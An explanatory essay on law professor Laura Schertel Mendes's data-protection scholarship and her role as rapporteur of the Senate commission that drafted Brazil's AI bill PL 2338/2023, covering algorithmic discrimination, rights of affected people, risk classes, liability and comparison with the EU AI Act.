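# Laura Schertel Mendes and the drafting of Brazil's AI bill

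## Mendes's data-protection scholarship before the AI commission

Laura Schertel Mendes, a Brazilian law professor, was rapporteur (the person who prepares a commission's report and text) of the commission of jurists that drafted an artificial intelligence law for Brazil's Senate in 2022. The draft became bill PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Mendes came to this work from data protection, the law on what companies and governments may do with information about people. Knowing what she had argued in that field makes much of the draft easier to follow.

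Mendes teaches at the University of Brasília and at IDP, a teaching and research institute in the same city, where she directs a centre on law, the internet and society. Her doctorate, from the Humboldt University in Berlin, dealt with risk and consent in the private sector's use of personal data. Stanford HAI's short profile, *Laura Schertel Mendes*, also lists a visiting post in Frankfurt and a seat on Brazil's National Data Protection and Privacy Council. She has served on the board of Brasilcon, an institute for consumer law. Her German training and her background in consumer law both influenced her writing.

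Mendes co-wrote the preliminary draft of Brazil's general data protection law, known by its Portuguese initials as the LGPD, according to the author's note in her *Autodeterminação informativa* (2020). The bill started in the Chamber of Deputies in 2012, passed both houses of Congress in 2018 and took effect as law in September 2020.

The LGPD applies to companies in every sector and to public bodies. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground from a fixed list. Consent is one ground and the protection of credit is another, so a lender can often score an applicant without asking permission. People may see their data, correct it and demand the deletion of data that a company did not need to keep. A national authority, the ANPD, enforces the law and can fine a company up to 2 percent of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais.

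### Informational self-determination

Most of Mendes's work centers on informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about them. The term comes from an expert report that Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues wrote for West Germany's Interior Ministry in 1971. The German Constitutional Court gave the right constitutional status in a 1983 judgment on the national census.

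To show what changed that year, Mendes goes back to two older cases in which the court's decision depended on the kind of information involved. In 1969 the court examined a sample census that included a question about people's holiday trips. It allowed the question because the answers concerned the outside world and were not secret, so they fell outside a person's intimate sphere. A year later it applied the same test to a couple's divorce files and found them intimate, so officials running a disciplinary inquiry could normally read them only if both spouses agreed.

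German scholars criticized this test because people differ in what they regard as private, so no fixed boundary fits everyone. They also argued that the sensitivity of a fact depends on who receives it and for what purpose, so it cannot be judged from the fact alone.

The census law that reached the court in 1983 covered population, occupations, homes and workplaces. Little of this information was intimate, and the law might well have survived intact under the old test. But the judges considered that linked computer systems could use the answers to assemble a full profile of a person, who could not check whether it was accurate or where it went. Citizens who cannot tell who knows what about them may stop acting freely, and the court saw this as harm to democracy as well as to the individual. It derived a right to decide on the collection and use of one's own data from the constitutional protections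 of human dignity and the free development of personality. The right covered all personal data because the court considered no data insignificant under automated processing.

The right was never absolute. The state may override it for a prevailing public interest, provided a clear and proportionate law allows this and organisational safeguards are in place. The court left most of the census programme intact but struck down the rules on passing on personal data.

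Mendes (2018), in *Habeas data e autodeterminação informativa*, gives examples of why a guarantee of secrecy is too narrow. Some employers consult blacklists of workers who have sued earlier employers. Court filings are generally public, so the blacklists reveal no secrets, but the workers still lose the jobs. Someone who films and registers the people at a demonstration captures only what any passer-by could see, yet some of those people may stay at home next time. Making more information confidential would solve neither problem, so Mendes wants the law to govern how information flows and the purpose for which it is used.

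Consumer law matters here because a right to decide does little for a person who cannot refuse. Mendes describes the case of a German woman whose life insurance included disability cover. When she claimed on it, the insurer wanted a general release to question her doctors, hospitals, health insurer and employers. She struck out the clause and offered to authorise each request separately. The insurer refused, and every lower court sided with it. The Constitutional Court ruled in her favour because her only real alternative had been to go without the insurance, so her consent would have been voluntary in appearance only. Insurers could still ask for a general release, but they had to offer another option. They could charge customers for its extra cost, as long as the charge did not prevent customers from exercising their right to decide.

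Mendes concludes from this that the state has a duty to protect people against merely apparent consent, especially where one side has much more power, as in employment and consumer contracts. In her 2014 book, *Privacidade, proteção de dados e defesa do consumidor*, she had already paired data protection with consumer defence and, in the subtitle, called the result a new fundamental right. Brazil then had no general data-protection law, only rules scattered across the consumer code, the credit-registry law, the law on access to public information and the new internet law.

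This position is somewhat strained, because the concept rests on individual control, and Mendes accepts, following the German jurist Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, that people using modern networks have often lost control altogether. Her answer is to put more of the burden on legislators, courts and an independent supervisor. "Self-determination" may no longer be the right word for that, but the approach has a clear practical advantage, since a duty on a company protects people who never read the terms.

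### From habeas data to a constitutional right

Brazil's 1988 constitution did not mention data protection. It protected private life and the secrecy of communications, but the Supreme Court interpreted the secrecy guarantee as covering data in transit between two parties, not data stored on a computer. The constitution also included habeas data, a court action that lets people see and correct the information government or public databases hold about them. Lawyers had long dismissed it as a leftover of the transition from dictatorship, when its main purpose was to open the regime's files.

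Mendes reasoned that if the constitution gives people an action to obtain and correct their data, called habeas data, there must be some right that the action serves. She found support in RE 673.707, a Supreme Court case about a taxpayer's access to an internal accounts system of the federal revenue service. Justice Luiz Fux defined the records open to habeas data broadly, as anything that concerns the person directly or indirectly. Mendes read that definition together with the clauses on private life and human dignity, and concluded that the constitution already contained a fundamental right to data protection.

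Brazil still needed a constitutional right to data protection in 2018, even with the LGPD just signed, because one ordinary law cannot restrain another. Congress could authorise blanket surveillance, or let the tax authority feed racial data into an algorithm that looks for debtors, and the LGPD would not prevent it. West Germany already had a federal data law and data authorities in 1983, and its parliament still passed the census law.

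A test came less than two years later, on 17 April 2020, when the federal government issued Provisional Measure 954. The measure had the force of law at once but would lapse unless Congress approved it. It ordered telephone companies to give the statistics agency, IBGE, the names, numbers and addresses of their customers, some 226 million of them. Data Privacy Brasil (2020), a research association admitted to the case, explained to the court that the pandemic had stopped IBGE's face-to-face interviews and that the government wanted to avoid a gap in official statistics. The federal bar association and four political parties challenged the measure, and the case is known by the number of the bar's action, ADI 6387.

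Telephone directories once published names, numbers and addresses, so a claim based on secrecy would have been weak. Data Privacy Brasil argued in its brief that secrecy was a conceptual trap and that the real issue was data protection. Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure. In May, before the LGPD was in force, the full court confirmed the suspension and recognised a fundamental right to data protection. Cunha (2021) finds that the German census judgment influenced the ruling.

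Mendes's 2018 article described this kind of conflict before the decision, and a few months after it Mendes and Fonseca commented on the ruling in a consumer-law journal, in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados* (2020). Constitutional Amendment 115 of 2022 then added the protection of personal data to the fundamental rights in article 5, as item LXXIX, according to *Personal Data Protection and State Surveillance* (2023). The amendment made Mendes's derivation of the right from habeas data unnecessary. It is hard to say how much of the credit is hers, because other jurists had argued for the same right for years and anyone could borrow from the German judgment.

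### Four kinds of algorithmic discrimination

By 2019 Mendes was writing about how organisations use the data they hold, which is very often to sort people. *Discriminação Algorítmica* (Mendes and Mattiuzzo, 2019), written with the competition lawyer Marcela Mattiuzzo, defines algorithmic discrimination broadly. The definition covers predictions that rest on bad statistics, as well as statistically sound predictions that treat a person only as a member of a group.

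The second half of the definition needs some defence, because sound generalisations are common. Mendes and Mattiuzzo borrow an example from the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that bulldogs have bad hips. Most bulldogs may have good hips, but bad hips are more common among bulldogs than among dogs in general, which is enough to make the generalisation useful. The law relies on generalisations too. A minimum voting age excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would vote responsibly, and society accepts this. Mendes and Mattiuzzo therefore cannot object to all generalisations. They have to explain when a sound one is nevertheless wrong, and they offer four types to do so.

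- Statistical error. Someone collected the data wrongly, or the code miscounts them. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which put errors in American credit reports at between 10 and 21 percent, depending on the kind of error.
- Generalisation. The model works, but this person is an exception. A well-paid applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood, the lender's model knows only the address, and the applicant gets a poor person's score.
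- Use of sensitive information. A credit score takes account of an applicant's religion, which Brazil's credit-registry law forbids. The prediction may be accurate, and the harm falls on the whole group rather than on its exceptions.
- Limits on the exercise of rights. German credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who asked to see their scores, because frequent askers seemed likelier to default. Germany changed its data protection law to stop bureaus from holding the use of a legal right against anyone.

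The third type, which involves sensitive data, is discriminatory only if the trait also marks out a historically disadvantaged group or is "endogenous", meaning that the discrimination helps to produce the pattern it relies on. For example, employers who expect women to have interrupted careers hire fewer women, and so help to cause those interruptions. Mendes and Mattiuzzo accept higher car insurance premiums for young men, although sex may be a sensitive trait, because charging young men more does not cause them to crash.

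The four types overlap in places. The first two concern how a prediction goes wrong, the third concerns the data used, and the fourth concerns a right that the prediction burdens. The address produces a wrong generalisation about the well-paid applicant, but if the poor neighbourhood is also mostly Black, the address may also stand in for race across the neighbourhood as a whole. Mendes and Mattiuzzo explicitly include such proxies in the third type. The line between the first two types is also thin, and the applicant cannot see it from outside. If the lender held the applicant's income and the model ignored it, that is an error, since the first type includes failing to count available data, whereas it is a generalisation if the lender never asked for the income.

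The typology is more useful as a guide to remedies. Correcting the data fixes an error, and more information about the individual fixes a bad generalisation. Neither helps with the last two types, where the prediction may be accurate and the remedy is to forbid use of the input.

The article's legal analysis is thinner. Its full title lists a concept, a legal basis and a typology, but no section sets out the legal basis. Mendes and Mattiuzzo rely on specific prohibitions, such as the one on using religion in credit scores. The LGPD's general principle against processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes would be the natural legal basis, but they mention the LGPD only in passing.

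### Article 20 and the credit score

Article 20 of the LGPD is the provision closest to these cases. It allows a person to request review of a decision that is based solely on automated processing of personal data and affects their interests, expressly including decisions that define their consumer or credit profile. The person may also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to the company's trade secrets. If the company cites trade secrets to withhold this information, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

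The applicant from the poor neighbourhood can therefore find out that their address counted against them and ask the lender to review the decision. The August 2018 text required the reviewer to be a natural person, but a provisional measure that December, which also created the ANPD, removed that requirement. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause. Under the remaining wording, a lender can argue that review by a second program is enough.

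Mendes and Mattiuzzo published their article at the end of 2019, after the veto, and supported human review. They argued that the reviewer should understand the algorithmic process and have the power to change the decision, and should ideally prompt a re-examination of the system when the same mistake is likely to recur. They also wanted those who design a system to have training in its ethical effects and come from varied backgrounds, and wanted someone to test its results on people before anyone relies on it.

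They were less definite about explanation. They discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after a program called COMPAS rated him likely to reoffend. His lawyers could not examine how the program had reached the rating, because its method was confidential. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge had not relied on the rating alone. Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, argue for opening credit-scoring systems, including their code, to public inspection. Joshua Kroll and colleagues reply that openness can help people game a system, and that published code often does not allow anyone to verify what a program will do. They add that a program with a random element will not give the same result twice, and that a system that keeps learning will change after it has been inspected.

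Mendes and Mattiuzzo report this dispute without settling it, but they insist on separating explanation from transparency. An explanation is an understandable account of how particular inputs led to a particular conclusion. The rejected applicant needs to know that the address mattered and whether a different one would have changed the result, and pages of source code would not show this. Article 20 is closer to requiring this kind of explanation than to requiring full disclosure, although its reference to "criteria and procedures" leaves room for a company to describe its model in general and say nothing about the individual case.

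Even generous explanation and competent review have a limit that follows from the typology, because they handle one complaint at a time. A reviewer can correct a wrong income figure or make allowance for an unusual applicant. But if the score is accurate and the problem is that it draws on religion, the reviewer will find nothing to correct in the individual file, and most people in the group will never complain. This is a reason to examine systems before anyone uses them, as Mendes and Mattiuzzo proposed, but article 20 does not require such examination. The dispute over the reviewer also continued after the veto. De Paulo (2025) wrote a dissertation on whether automated decisions under the LGPD can do without human intervention, with credit scoring and private insurance as the main cases.

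Mendes did part of this work with Danilo Doneda, a jurist whose 2006 book on the passage from privacy to data protection was one of the first on the subject in Brazil. They wrote a chapter on Brazilian data protection for a European volume in 2014 and, with two others, an article on artificial intelligence in 2018. They also helped coordinate the *Tratado de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a large collective treatise on the field. Mendes and Doneda both served on a commission of jurists that the president of the Chamber of Deputies appointed to draft a law on personal data in policing and criminal prosecution, areas that the LGPD leaves to separate legislation. It delivered its draft in November 2020.

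## The 2022 commission of jurists and the law it drafted

The Chamber of Deputies had already passed an AI bill when the Senate turned to Mendes. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020 as PL 21/2020, and Deputy Luisa Canziani, the rapporteur, later rewrote it. The Chamber approved her version on 29 September 2021, by 413 votes to 15. The bill set out foundations, guidelines and principles, such as human-centredness, non-discrimination and transparency (Palhares, 2021, *Câmara dos Deputados aprova Projeto de Lei que cria Marco Legal*).

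The bill required little else. Regulators were to compare a system's risks with its potential benefits and with the risks of similar systems that use no AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* (2021). A person harmed by a system would normally have to prove that someone was at fault. The bill banned no uses and listed none as high-risk. Canziani's reason, quoted by Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, was that people who do not yet understand a technology tend to regulate it too heavily and discourage its use. Canziani left bans and risk lists to later laws or to self-regulation by each industry.

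Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022), in *AI Regulation in Brazil*, object that the bill's ten articles were vague or silent on risk assessment and oversight, and in places weaker than the LGPD. The LGPD forbids discriminatory processing, while the bill only called for mitigating the possibility of it. On liability, they argue that an ordinary person cannot show where an AI system failed and who was to blame, and they compare requiring such proof to what Roman jurists called *probatio diabolica*, an impossible proof. The final text kept strict liability toward consumers and users of public services, so this objection applies mostly to people who are neither, such as job applicants.

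When presenting the commission's report in December 2022, Mendes called the bill a valuable and pioneering initiative that had adopted internationally recognised principles and identified companies' role in carrying them out. In May, however, Mendes had told the commission that experts firmly criticised the fault rule and that speakers on every panel wanted concrete duties as well as principles. The reasoning, according to the minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 6ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), was that principles can guide judges well but do not always make clear to a developer what to do.

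### How the commission worked

Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022, at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes. Its task was to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two smaller Senate bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the 18-member commission. Its members included Danilo Doneda, the consumer-law scholar Claudia Lima Marques and Miriam Wimmer of the ANPD.

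The commission first held four days of public hearings in April and May and a two-day international seminar in June, according to the official record (Senado Federal, 2022). More than 50 experts spoke at the hearings, and the commission received 102 written submissions. It also asked the Senate's legislative consultants to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. Five subgroups then drafted chapters on concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision.

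The members approved the report unanimously on 1 December. Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Mendes telling them that the report "is not mine, it is a collective report". That description seems accurate, since other members coordinated the subgroups that wrote the chapters. It is hard to tell who argued for what. Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records Villas Bôas Cueva's remark at the last meeting that members had voiced their opinions intensely in private meetings and very little in public ones. Several clauses resemble Mendes's earlier writing, but the public record does not establish that she proposed them.

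Doneda was too ill to attend the vote and died before the commission delivered its report on 6 December. The report was more than 900 pages long. In May 2023, Pacheco introduced the draft as a bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), which has 45 articles.

Mendes said the draft had three pillars: rights for affected people, a grading of risks, and governance duties for companies. The draft assigns these duties to two kinds of "AI agent". A supplier develops a system, or commissions one, to put on the market or use in its own service under its own name. An operator uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Other countries' texts often call the operator the "user", but Mendes explained that Brazilians would take that word to mean the final consumer.

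### Rights of affected people

Mendes said that the rights apply whatever a system's risk class, as long as it affects the person. That is correct, but some of them also depend on how serious the effect is. Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to:

- information before using the system or signing a contract, including whether a decision is automated, what part humans play in it and what categories of personal data the system uses;
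- an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction;
- fair treatment and the correction of discriminatory bias, whether direct or indirect;
- privacy and data protection under existing law.

The person also has the right to contest the result and to ask for a human to intervene or review it, but only if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests.

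The draft's right to an explanation is more specific than the one in article 20 of the LGPD. It covers the main factors behind the particular result, the data and their source, and how much the system contributed to the decision. The company must answer free of charge and in understandable terms within fifteen days, a deadline it may extend once by another fifteen. Unlike article 20, the draft covers recommendations, so a company cannot avoid this duty by having an employee sign off on what the system suggests.

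A person may contest a result because it rests on unsuitable data or unreliable statistics, or because it fails to properly consider individual characteristics. These grounds resemble the first two types of discrimination in Mendes and Mattiuzzo's article, error and generalisation. A separate ban on discrimination addresses proxies and sensitive data, and covers apparently neutral criteria that put a particular group at a disadvantage. A company may still treat groups differently if it can demonstrate a reasonable and legitimate justification. People can enforce all these rights individually or collectively, which matters when a system harms a whole group but few members complain.

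Under the draft, the operator need not provide human review if it is demonstrably impossible, but must then find another effective way to re-examine the decision and consider the person's arguments. If a result is hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety, the draft requires a human to make the final decision.

### Risk classes

Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must carry out a preliminary assessment and assign it a risk class. Mendes thought this would be simple, because the supplier only has to check the system's purpose against a list. Because companies classify their own systems, the draft requires them to keep a record of the assessment even when they conclude that the risk is not high. The supervisory authority may also reclassify a system and penalise a false or incomplete assessment.

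The draft bans three uses of AI as excessive risks. The first two are subliminal techniques that lead people to act in ways harmful to their health or safety, and exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end. Mendes noted that the consumer code already prohibited much of this. The third is social scoring, in which a public body gives people a universal score based on their behaviour or personality and uses it, illegitimately or disproportionately, to decide their access to goods, services or public policies.

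Live facial recognition was harder to settle. Some hearing participants wanted to ban it in public security, and arrest data supported their case. Figueira and colleagues report that a monitoring network counted 151 people arrested with the technology in five states between March and October 2019, and that 90.5 percent of those whose race was known were Black. The commission considered a complete ban but chose a more limited restriction. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, a Center for Human Rights and Global Justice text based on an interview with commission member Mariana Valente, describes it as a moratorium. Under the draft, police may not use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces until Congress passes a specific federal law. Even then, they need a court's authorisation connected to an individual prosecution, and may use it only to pursue crimes with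 a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or when a crime is in progress.

The high-risk list has fourteen entries. It covers critical infrastructure, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, health care, biometric identification and border control. It also includes self-driving vehicles when they could injure people. Three more entries concern policing and official investigations, including predictions of who will commit a crime.

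Mendes stressed that the list was exhaustive, because companies needed to know for certain whether it covered them. But the authority may add uses that meet just one of nine criteria, so that certainty is limited. One criterion, which a great many systems could meet, is that a system could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service. The main restraint is that the authority must first consult the relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

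### Governance duties

Every supplier and operator, whatever the system's risk level, must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, manage data to limit discriminatory bias, comply with data protection law and keep the system secure. They must also separate training data from test data.

Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems must also document how the systems work and the choices made in building them, keep automatic logs, and test for accuracy and robustness. They must take technical steps to make results explainable, and the team that designs a system should be inclusive. The people who supervise a system must understand its limits, know that humans tend to trust its results too readily, and be able to overrule or stop it.

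A high-risk system also needs an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how it may harm people's rights and how to reduce that harm. The assessors identify the risks, reduce them and keep monitoring the system while it is in use. They record the system's benefits, logic and test results, how likely and serious the harms are, and how many people could be affected. If the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The company sends the assessment to the authority, and the conclusions go into a public database with trade secrets removed.

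The draft requires assessors to have "functional independence", but they may be the company's own employees unless the authority requires outsiders. The assessment may therefore be only as thorough as the company wants, at least until the authority reads it.

Mendes reported a long debate about whether public bodies needed their own chapter. The commission settled on a single article of extra duties. A public body that plans to use a high-risk system must first hold a public consultation and hearing, and must record who uses the system and why. It must also guarantee citizens a human explanation and review. If it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the impact assessment, it must stop using the system. Private companies have no such duty to stop and need only describe and justify the remaining risk.

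### Liability and supervision

A supplier or operator that causes harm must repair it in full, however autonomous the system is. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, so the victim need not prove fault, and each company is liable in proportion to its part in the harm. For other systems, the law presumes fault unless the company proves otherwise. At the hearings, the AI scholar Dora Kaufman had described a European Parliament proposal that divided liability in the same way. A company is not liable if it proves that it did not market, use or profit from the system, or that the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an outside event beyond its control.

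The consumer code continues to govern harm to consumers. Mendes pointed out that liability under the code is joint as well as strict, so a consumer can claim full compensation from any responsible company, whereas the draft's own rule divides the amount owed among the companies.

Speakers at the hearings had disagreed about whether one central authority should supervise AI or each sector's regulator should handle its own field. Mendes argued for a central authority on practical grounds, because companies have to send their impact assessments somewhere, and someone has to update the high-risk list and check that high-risk systems meet their obligations. She also argued that without a single body in charge, no one could be sure how the law would apply. Under the draft, sector regulators keep their powers but must coordinate with the central authority.

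The commission left the choice of this authority to the federal executive and did not require the body to be independent of the government. This is a weakness in a law that also regulates public agencies, and Mendes had called for an independent supervisor in her own scholarship.

The authority can fine a company up to the same limits as the LGPD, suspend a system, or forbid the use of particular databases. For a prohibited system, a company faces at least a fine and a full or partial suspension of its activities.

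Two provisions are meant to help innovation. Companies may apply to test new systems in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under the authority's supervision, but they remain liable for harm to others. The draft also allows research bodies, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries to copy works automatically for text and data mining without infringing copyright. They may copy only what they need, and may not compete with the normal sale of the works or unjustifiably harm the copyright owners' economic interests. Other users may do the same if they had lawful access to the works and do not communicate them to the public. One speaker at the hearings had complained that people who mine data in Brazil often work at the edge of the law.

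The bill's justification says that protecting rights involves no trade-off with the economy. Bruno Bioni, who coordinated one of the subgroups, similarly argued when the commission delivered its report that one law could protect people and give companies predictable rules. A fixed high-risk list does serve both aims. But the draft also protects trade secrets, which somewhat reduces transparency, and excuses operators from human review when it is impossible. Ana Frazão, another member, had been more realistic at the first meeting, warning that regulating AI means managing a series of trade-offs (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

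### A refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software company, and the system refuses a personal loan to a well-paid applicant who lives in a poor neighbourhood. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. The software company is the supplier and the bank is the operator. If the bank had built the system for its own lending, it would be both.

The software company must classify the system before selling it. The draft requires "AI agents" generally to carry out an impact assessment, but does not say how the two companies should divide the work. The bank must keep logs, make sure someone has tested the system for reliability and bias, and have staff who can overrule it. Before the applicant applies, the bank must explain that a system will help decide, what kinds of data the system uses, and what part bank employees play.

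After the refusal, the applicant can ask for an explanation. The bank has fifteen days, or thirty if the case is complex, to name the main factors and explain how the criteria applied to this application. The bank may want to cite trade secrets. The article on explanations contains no exception for them, but the one on high-risk governance does, so the bank and the applicant could argue about which article prevails.

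If the bank answers that the address lowered the score, the applicant can correct any wrong data, object that the system ignored individual circumstances, and demand human review, but nothing in the draft entitles the applicant to the loan itself. The bank could hardly claim that human review is impossible, since an employee can reread the loan file. The applicant could also allege indirect discrimination, because the draft's protected characteristics include race, geographic origin and socioeconomic class. The bank would reply that predicting default is a legitimate aim and that addresses help it do so. The draft does not settle that argument, so the authority or a court would have to decide whether the justification is good enough.

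If the refusal was wrongful and cost the applicant money, both companies are strictly liable. A personal loan is usually a consumer contract, so the applicant can use the consumer code to claim the full amount from the bank. The bank can then try to recover a share from the software company. The applicant still has to show a loss and that the refusal caused it.

This applicant gains little on compensation over PL 21/2020, which also kept strict liability for consumers. The applicant gains more from the tests before the system is used and from the explanation and human review afterwards. The liability rule also changes for someone rejected for a job by a similar system, because a job applicant is not a consumer and would have had to prove fault under PL 21/2020.

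### Work, the environment and racism

Just after the vote, Juliano Maranhão, a member of the commission, pointed out two gaps in the draft, the effects of AI on employment and on the environment. He said that the commission had followed international practice and concentrated on relations between suppliers, operators, users and the people affected, and that these effects would need further debate and possibly later laws.

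This is a fair answer on job losses, which rules for individual systems could do little to prevent. The draft does cover decisions about people at work, classifying hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as high-risk uses. The answer is less convincing on the environment. The draft lists environmental protection among its foundations and requires companies to report serious environmental damage, but it doesn't require impact assessments to mention a system's energy use, which would have added only one line to an existing list.

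The objection about racism began with the commission's membership. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, pointed out that it had no Black or Indigenous members, and other critics noted its lack of regional diversity. The speakers at the hearings were more diverse. One of them, the researcher Tarcízio Silva, asked for an explicitly anti-racist law with the means to enforce it. Mendes took up the point in the May summary, saying that machine learning is very good at learning from past examples and that Brazil could not accept systems that carried its structural racism into the future. In December she said that the commission had kept structural racism in view throughout.

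The text partly supports this. It takes its definitions of discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism and requires companies to correct for "structural social biases" in their data. But the word "racism" appears only in the justification, as part of the convention's name, and not in any of the 45 articles.

One safeguard may make it harder to test for racial bias. Public bodies that use biometric systems may not process data on race unless a law expressly allows it, yet the same article requires them to use data that represent the affected population and have been tested for discriminatory bias. To find out whether a facial recognition system misidentifies Black people more often, testers have to record the race of the people in the test.

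## The bill in the Senate and the comparison with the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023, three months after Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the commission draft as PL 2338/2023, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine it with several other AI bills, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020. Senator Carlos Viana chaired the committee, and Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur. The committee was supposed to finish within 120 days but took almost sixteen months. The law firm Covington counted five extensions in a note to clients, *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024).

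### Mendes at the October 2023 hearing

On 17 October 2023 the committee heard Mendes and four other former members of the commission. She had about ten minutes, and her whole statement is in the transcript, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

Mendes began by saying that AI systems learn from data about past human behaviour and repeat its faults. Her first example was Amazon's hiring software. The company had mostly hired men for certain jobs, and a system trained on those records discriminated against women. Her second example was facial recognition in policing. She cited the researcher Pablo Nunes, who found that most of the people arrested through its use were Black. His finding does not show how many of the arrests were mistakes, or how much of the disparity comes from where the police put their cameras.

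She concluded that the law must provide ways to correct these systems when they fail. People need to know the criteria a system uses to evaluate them, and a company or a person, never the system, must be responsible for the result.

Mendes then described the bill as a combination of two regulatory models, one that gives rights to the people affected and one that adjusts a company's duties to the risk. Duties vary under the second model because a spam filter or a program that sorts animal pictures can do much less damage than facial recognition that leads to an arrest or a program that scores borrowers. Combining the models makes sense because a law based only on risk puts duties on companies but gives a rejected borrower no rights to invoke against the lender.

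She defended the draft's hybrid model of supervision, which combined a central coordinating authority with sector regulators. She ended with the municipal elections due in 2024 and the risk that AI would help people mislead voters.

Fabricio da Mota Alves, who spoke next, thought the argument over whether to regulate AI at all was finished. But in December Senator Marcos Pontes, who had opened the hearing, presented a rival text that left out the chapters on rights and governance, as well as algorithmic impact assessments.

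### Whether Brazil copied the EU

In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, Mendes and Beatriz Kira, a law lecturer at the University of Sussex, called the Pontes text a setback and described impact assessments as the foundation of any risk-based approach (Mendes and Kira, 2023). The article appeared on 21 December, less than two weeks after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, and much of it discusses how the Brazilian bill relates to the Act.

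Mendes and Kira rejected two common descriptions of the Brazilian bill, as a legal transplant (a rule that one country takes from another's legal system) and as a product of the "Brussels effect". That effect is the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad because companies that need the European market adopt them everywhere and other governments then follow. They accepted that the bill resembles the AI Act in many respects, including its risk-based approach, list of high-risk uses and ban on social scoring. But they argued that Brazil was developing its own way of regulating AI, mainly because the bill gives individuals rights and ways to enforce them.

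Covington took the other view a year later and told its clients that the bill "is modeled on the EU AI Act".

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Polytechnic of Turin, had offered an explanation for the similarities in November 2023, at a conference organised by IDP, where Mendes teaches. According to the university's summary, *Professor Mantelero in Brasilia to discuss the Brazilian and EU approach* (2023), he considered the Brussels effect a superficial and even neo-colonialist reading. He pointed to Brazil's legal culture, which is close to Europe's and was influenced by Italian scholars in the past, and to a similar economic position, since foreign companies dominate both AI markets. He argued that the United States has less need of binding rules because it can steer its own AI companies by informal pressure.

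This is a plausible account of why a European model would suit Brazil. It doesn't show that the commission did without one.

The jurists almost certainly did not draw up their lists of prohibited and high-risk uses independently of the EU, and Mendes and Kira do not claim otherwise. The EU's original proposal, from April 2021, banned harmful subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities, and it restricted live facial recognition by the police. The commission draft of December 2022 prohibited or restricted the same four things. Most of its high-risk list also matches the EU's, including the entry on dispatching emergency services. The Brazilian list adds health care and self-driving vehicles, though the EU deals with medical devices and vehicles largely through its product-safety laws.

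Their case is much stronger on individual rights. The EU's 2021 proposal gave affected people no such rights. The final Act lets them complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, but EU legislators added both rights after the Brazilian commission finished its draft. Europeans can also demand human intervention in some fully automated decisions under the EU's general data protection law. The Brazilian draft put such rights into the AI law itself and applied them to recommendations as well as decisions. Its provisions resemble the LGPD and Mendes's scholarship more than anything in the AI Act. Some of that scholarship is German, but the German Constitutional Court's influence on Brazilian jurists is distinct from the influence of the EU's market.

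The Brazilian bill has a chapter on liability, which Mendes and Kira present as part of its rights-based approach. The AI Act has no rules on compensation. The European Commission proposed some in a separate directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The chapter therefore distinguishes the bill from the AI Act, but its content is less original because it matches the European Parliament's earlier proposal.

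Mantelero thought the Brazilian bill was better designed in some respects. It required both suppliers and operators to assess the impact of high-risk systems, whereas the final AI Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. But he objected that operators had to assess only the uses that suppliers had identified as high-risk, even though a supplier cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use its system.

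The bill and the EU AI Act are closer on supervision than their supporters and critics often suggest. The EU created an AI Office, but its direct powers mostly concern general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other systems, and financial supervisors can oversee those that banks use. Mendes's hybrid is broadly similar to this arrangement.

The commission seems to have taken its risk categories largely from the EU and added a set of rights from Brazilian data protection and consumer law. "Transplant" is therefore a fair word for the risk categories but not for the rights, much of which the Senate then weakened.

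### From the commission draft to the Senate text

Gomes presented a first substitute text in April 2024 and revised it several times. Senators proposed 198 amendments in committee, and he accepted 85 of them in whole or in part. According to the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill, the plenary changed only some wording in article 44, so the Senate text is in substance the one the committee approved on 5 December.

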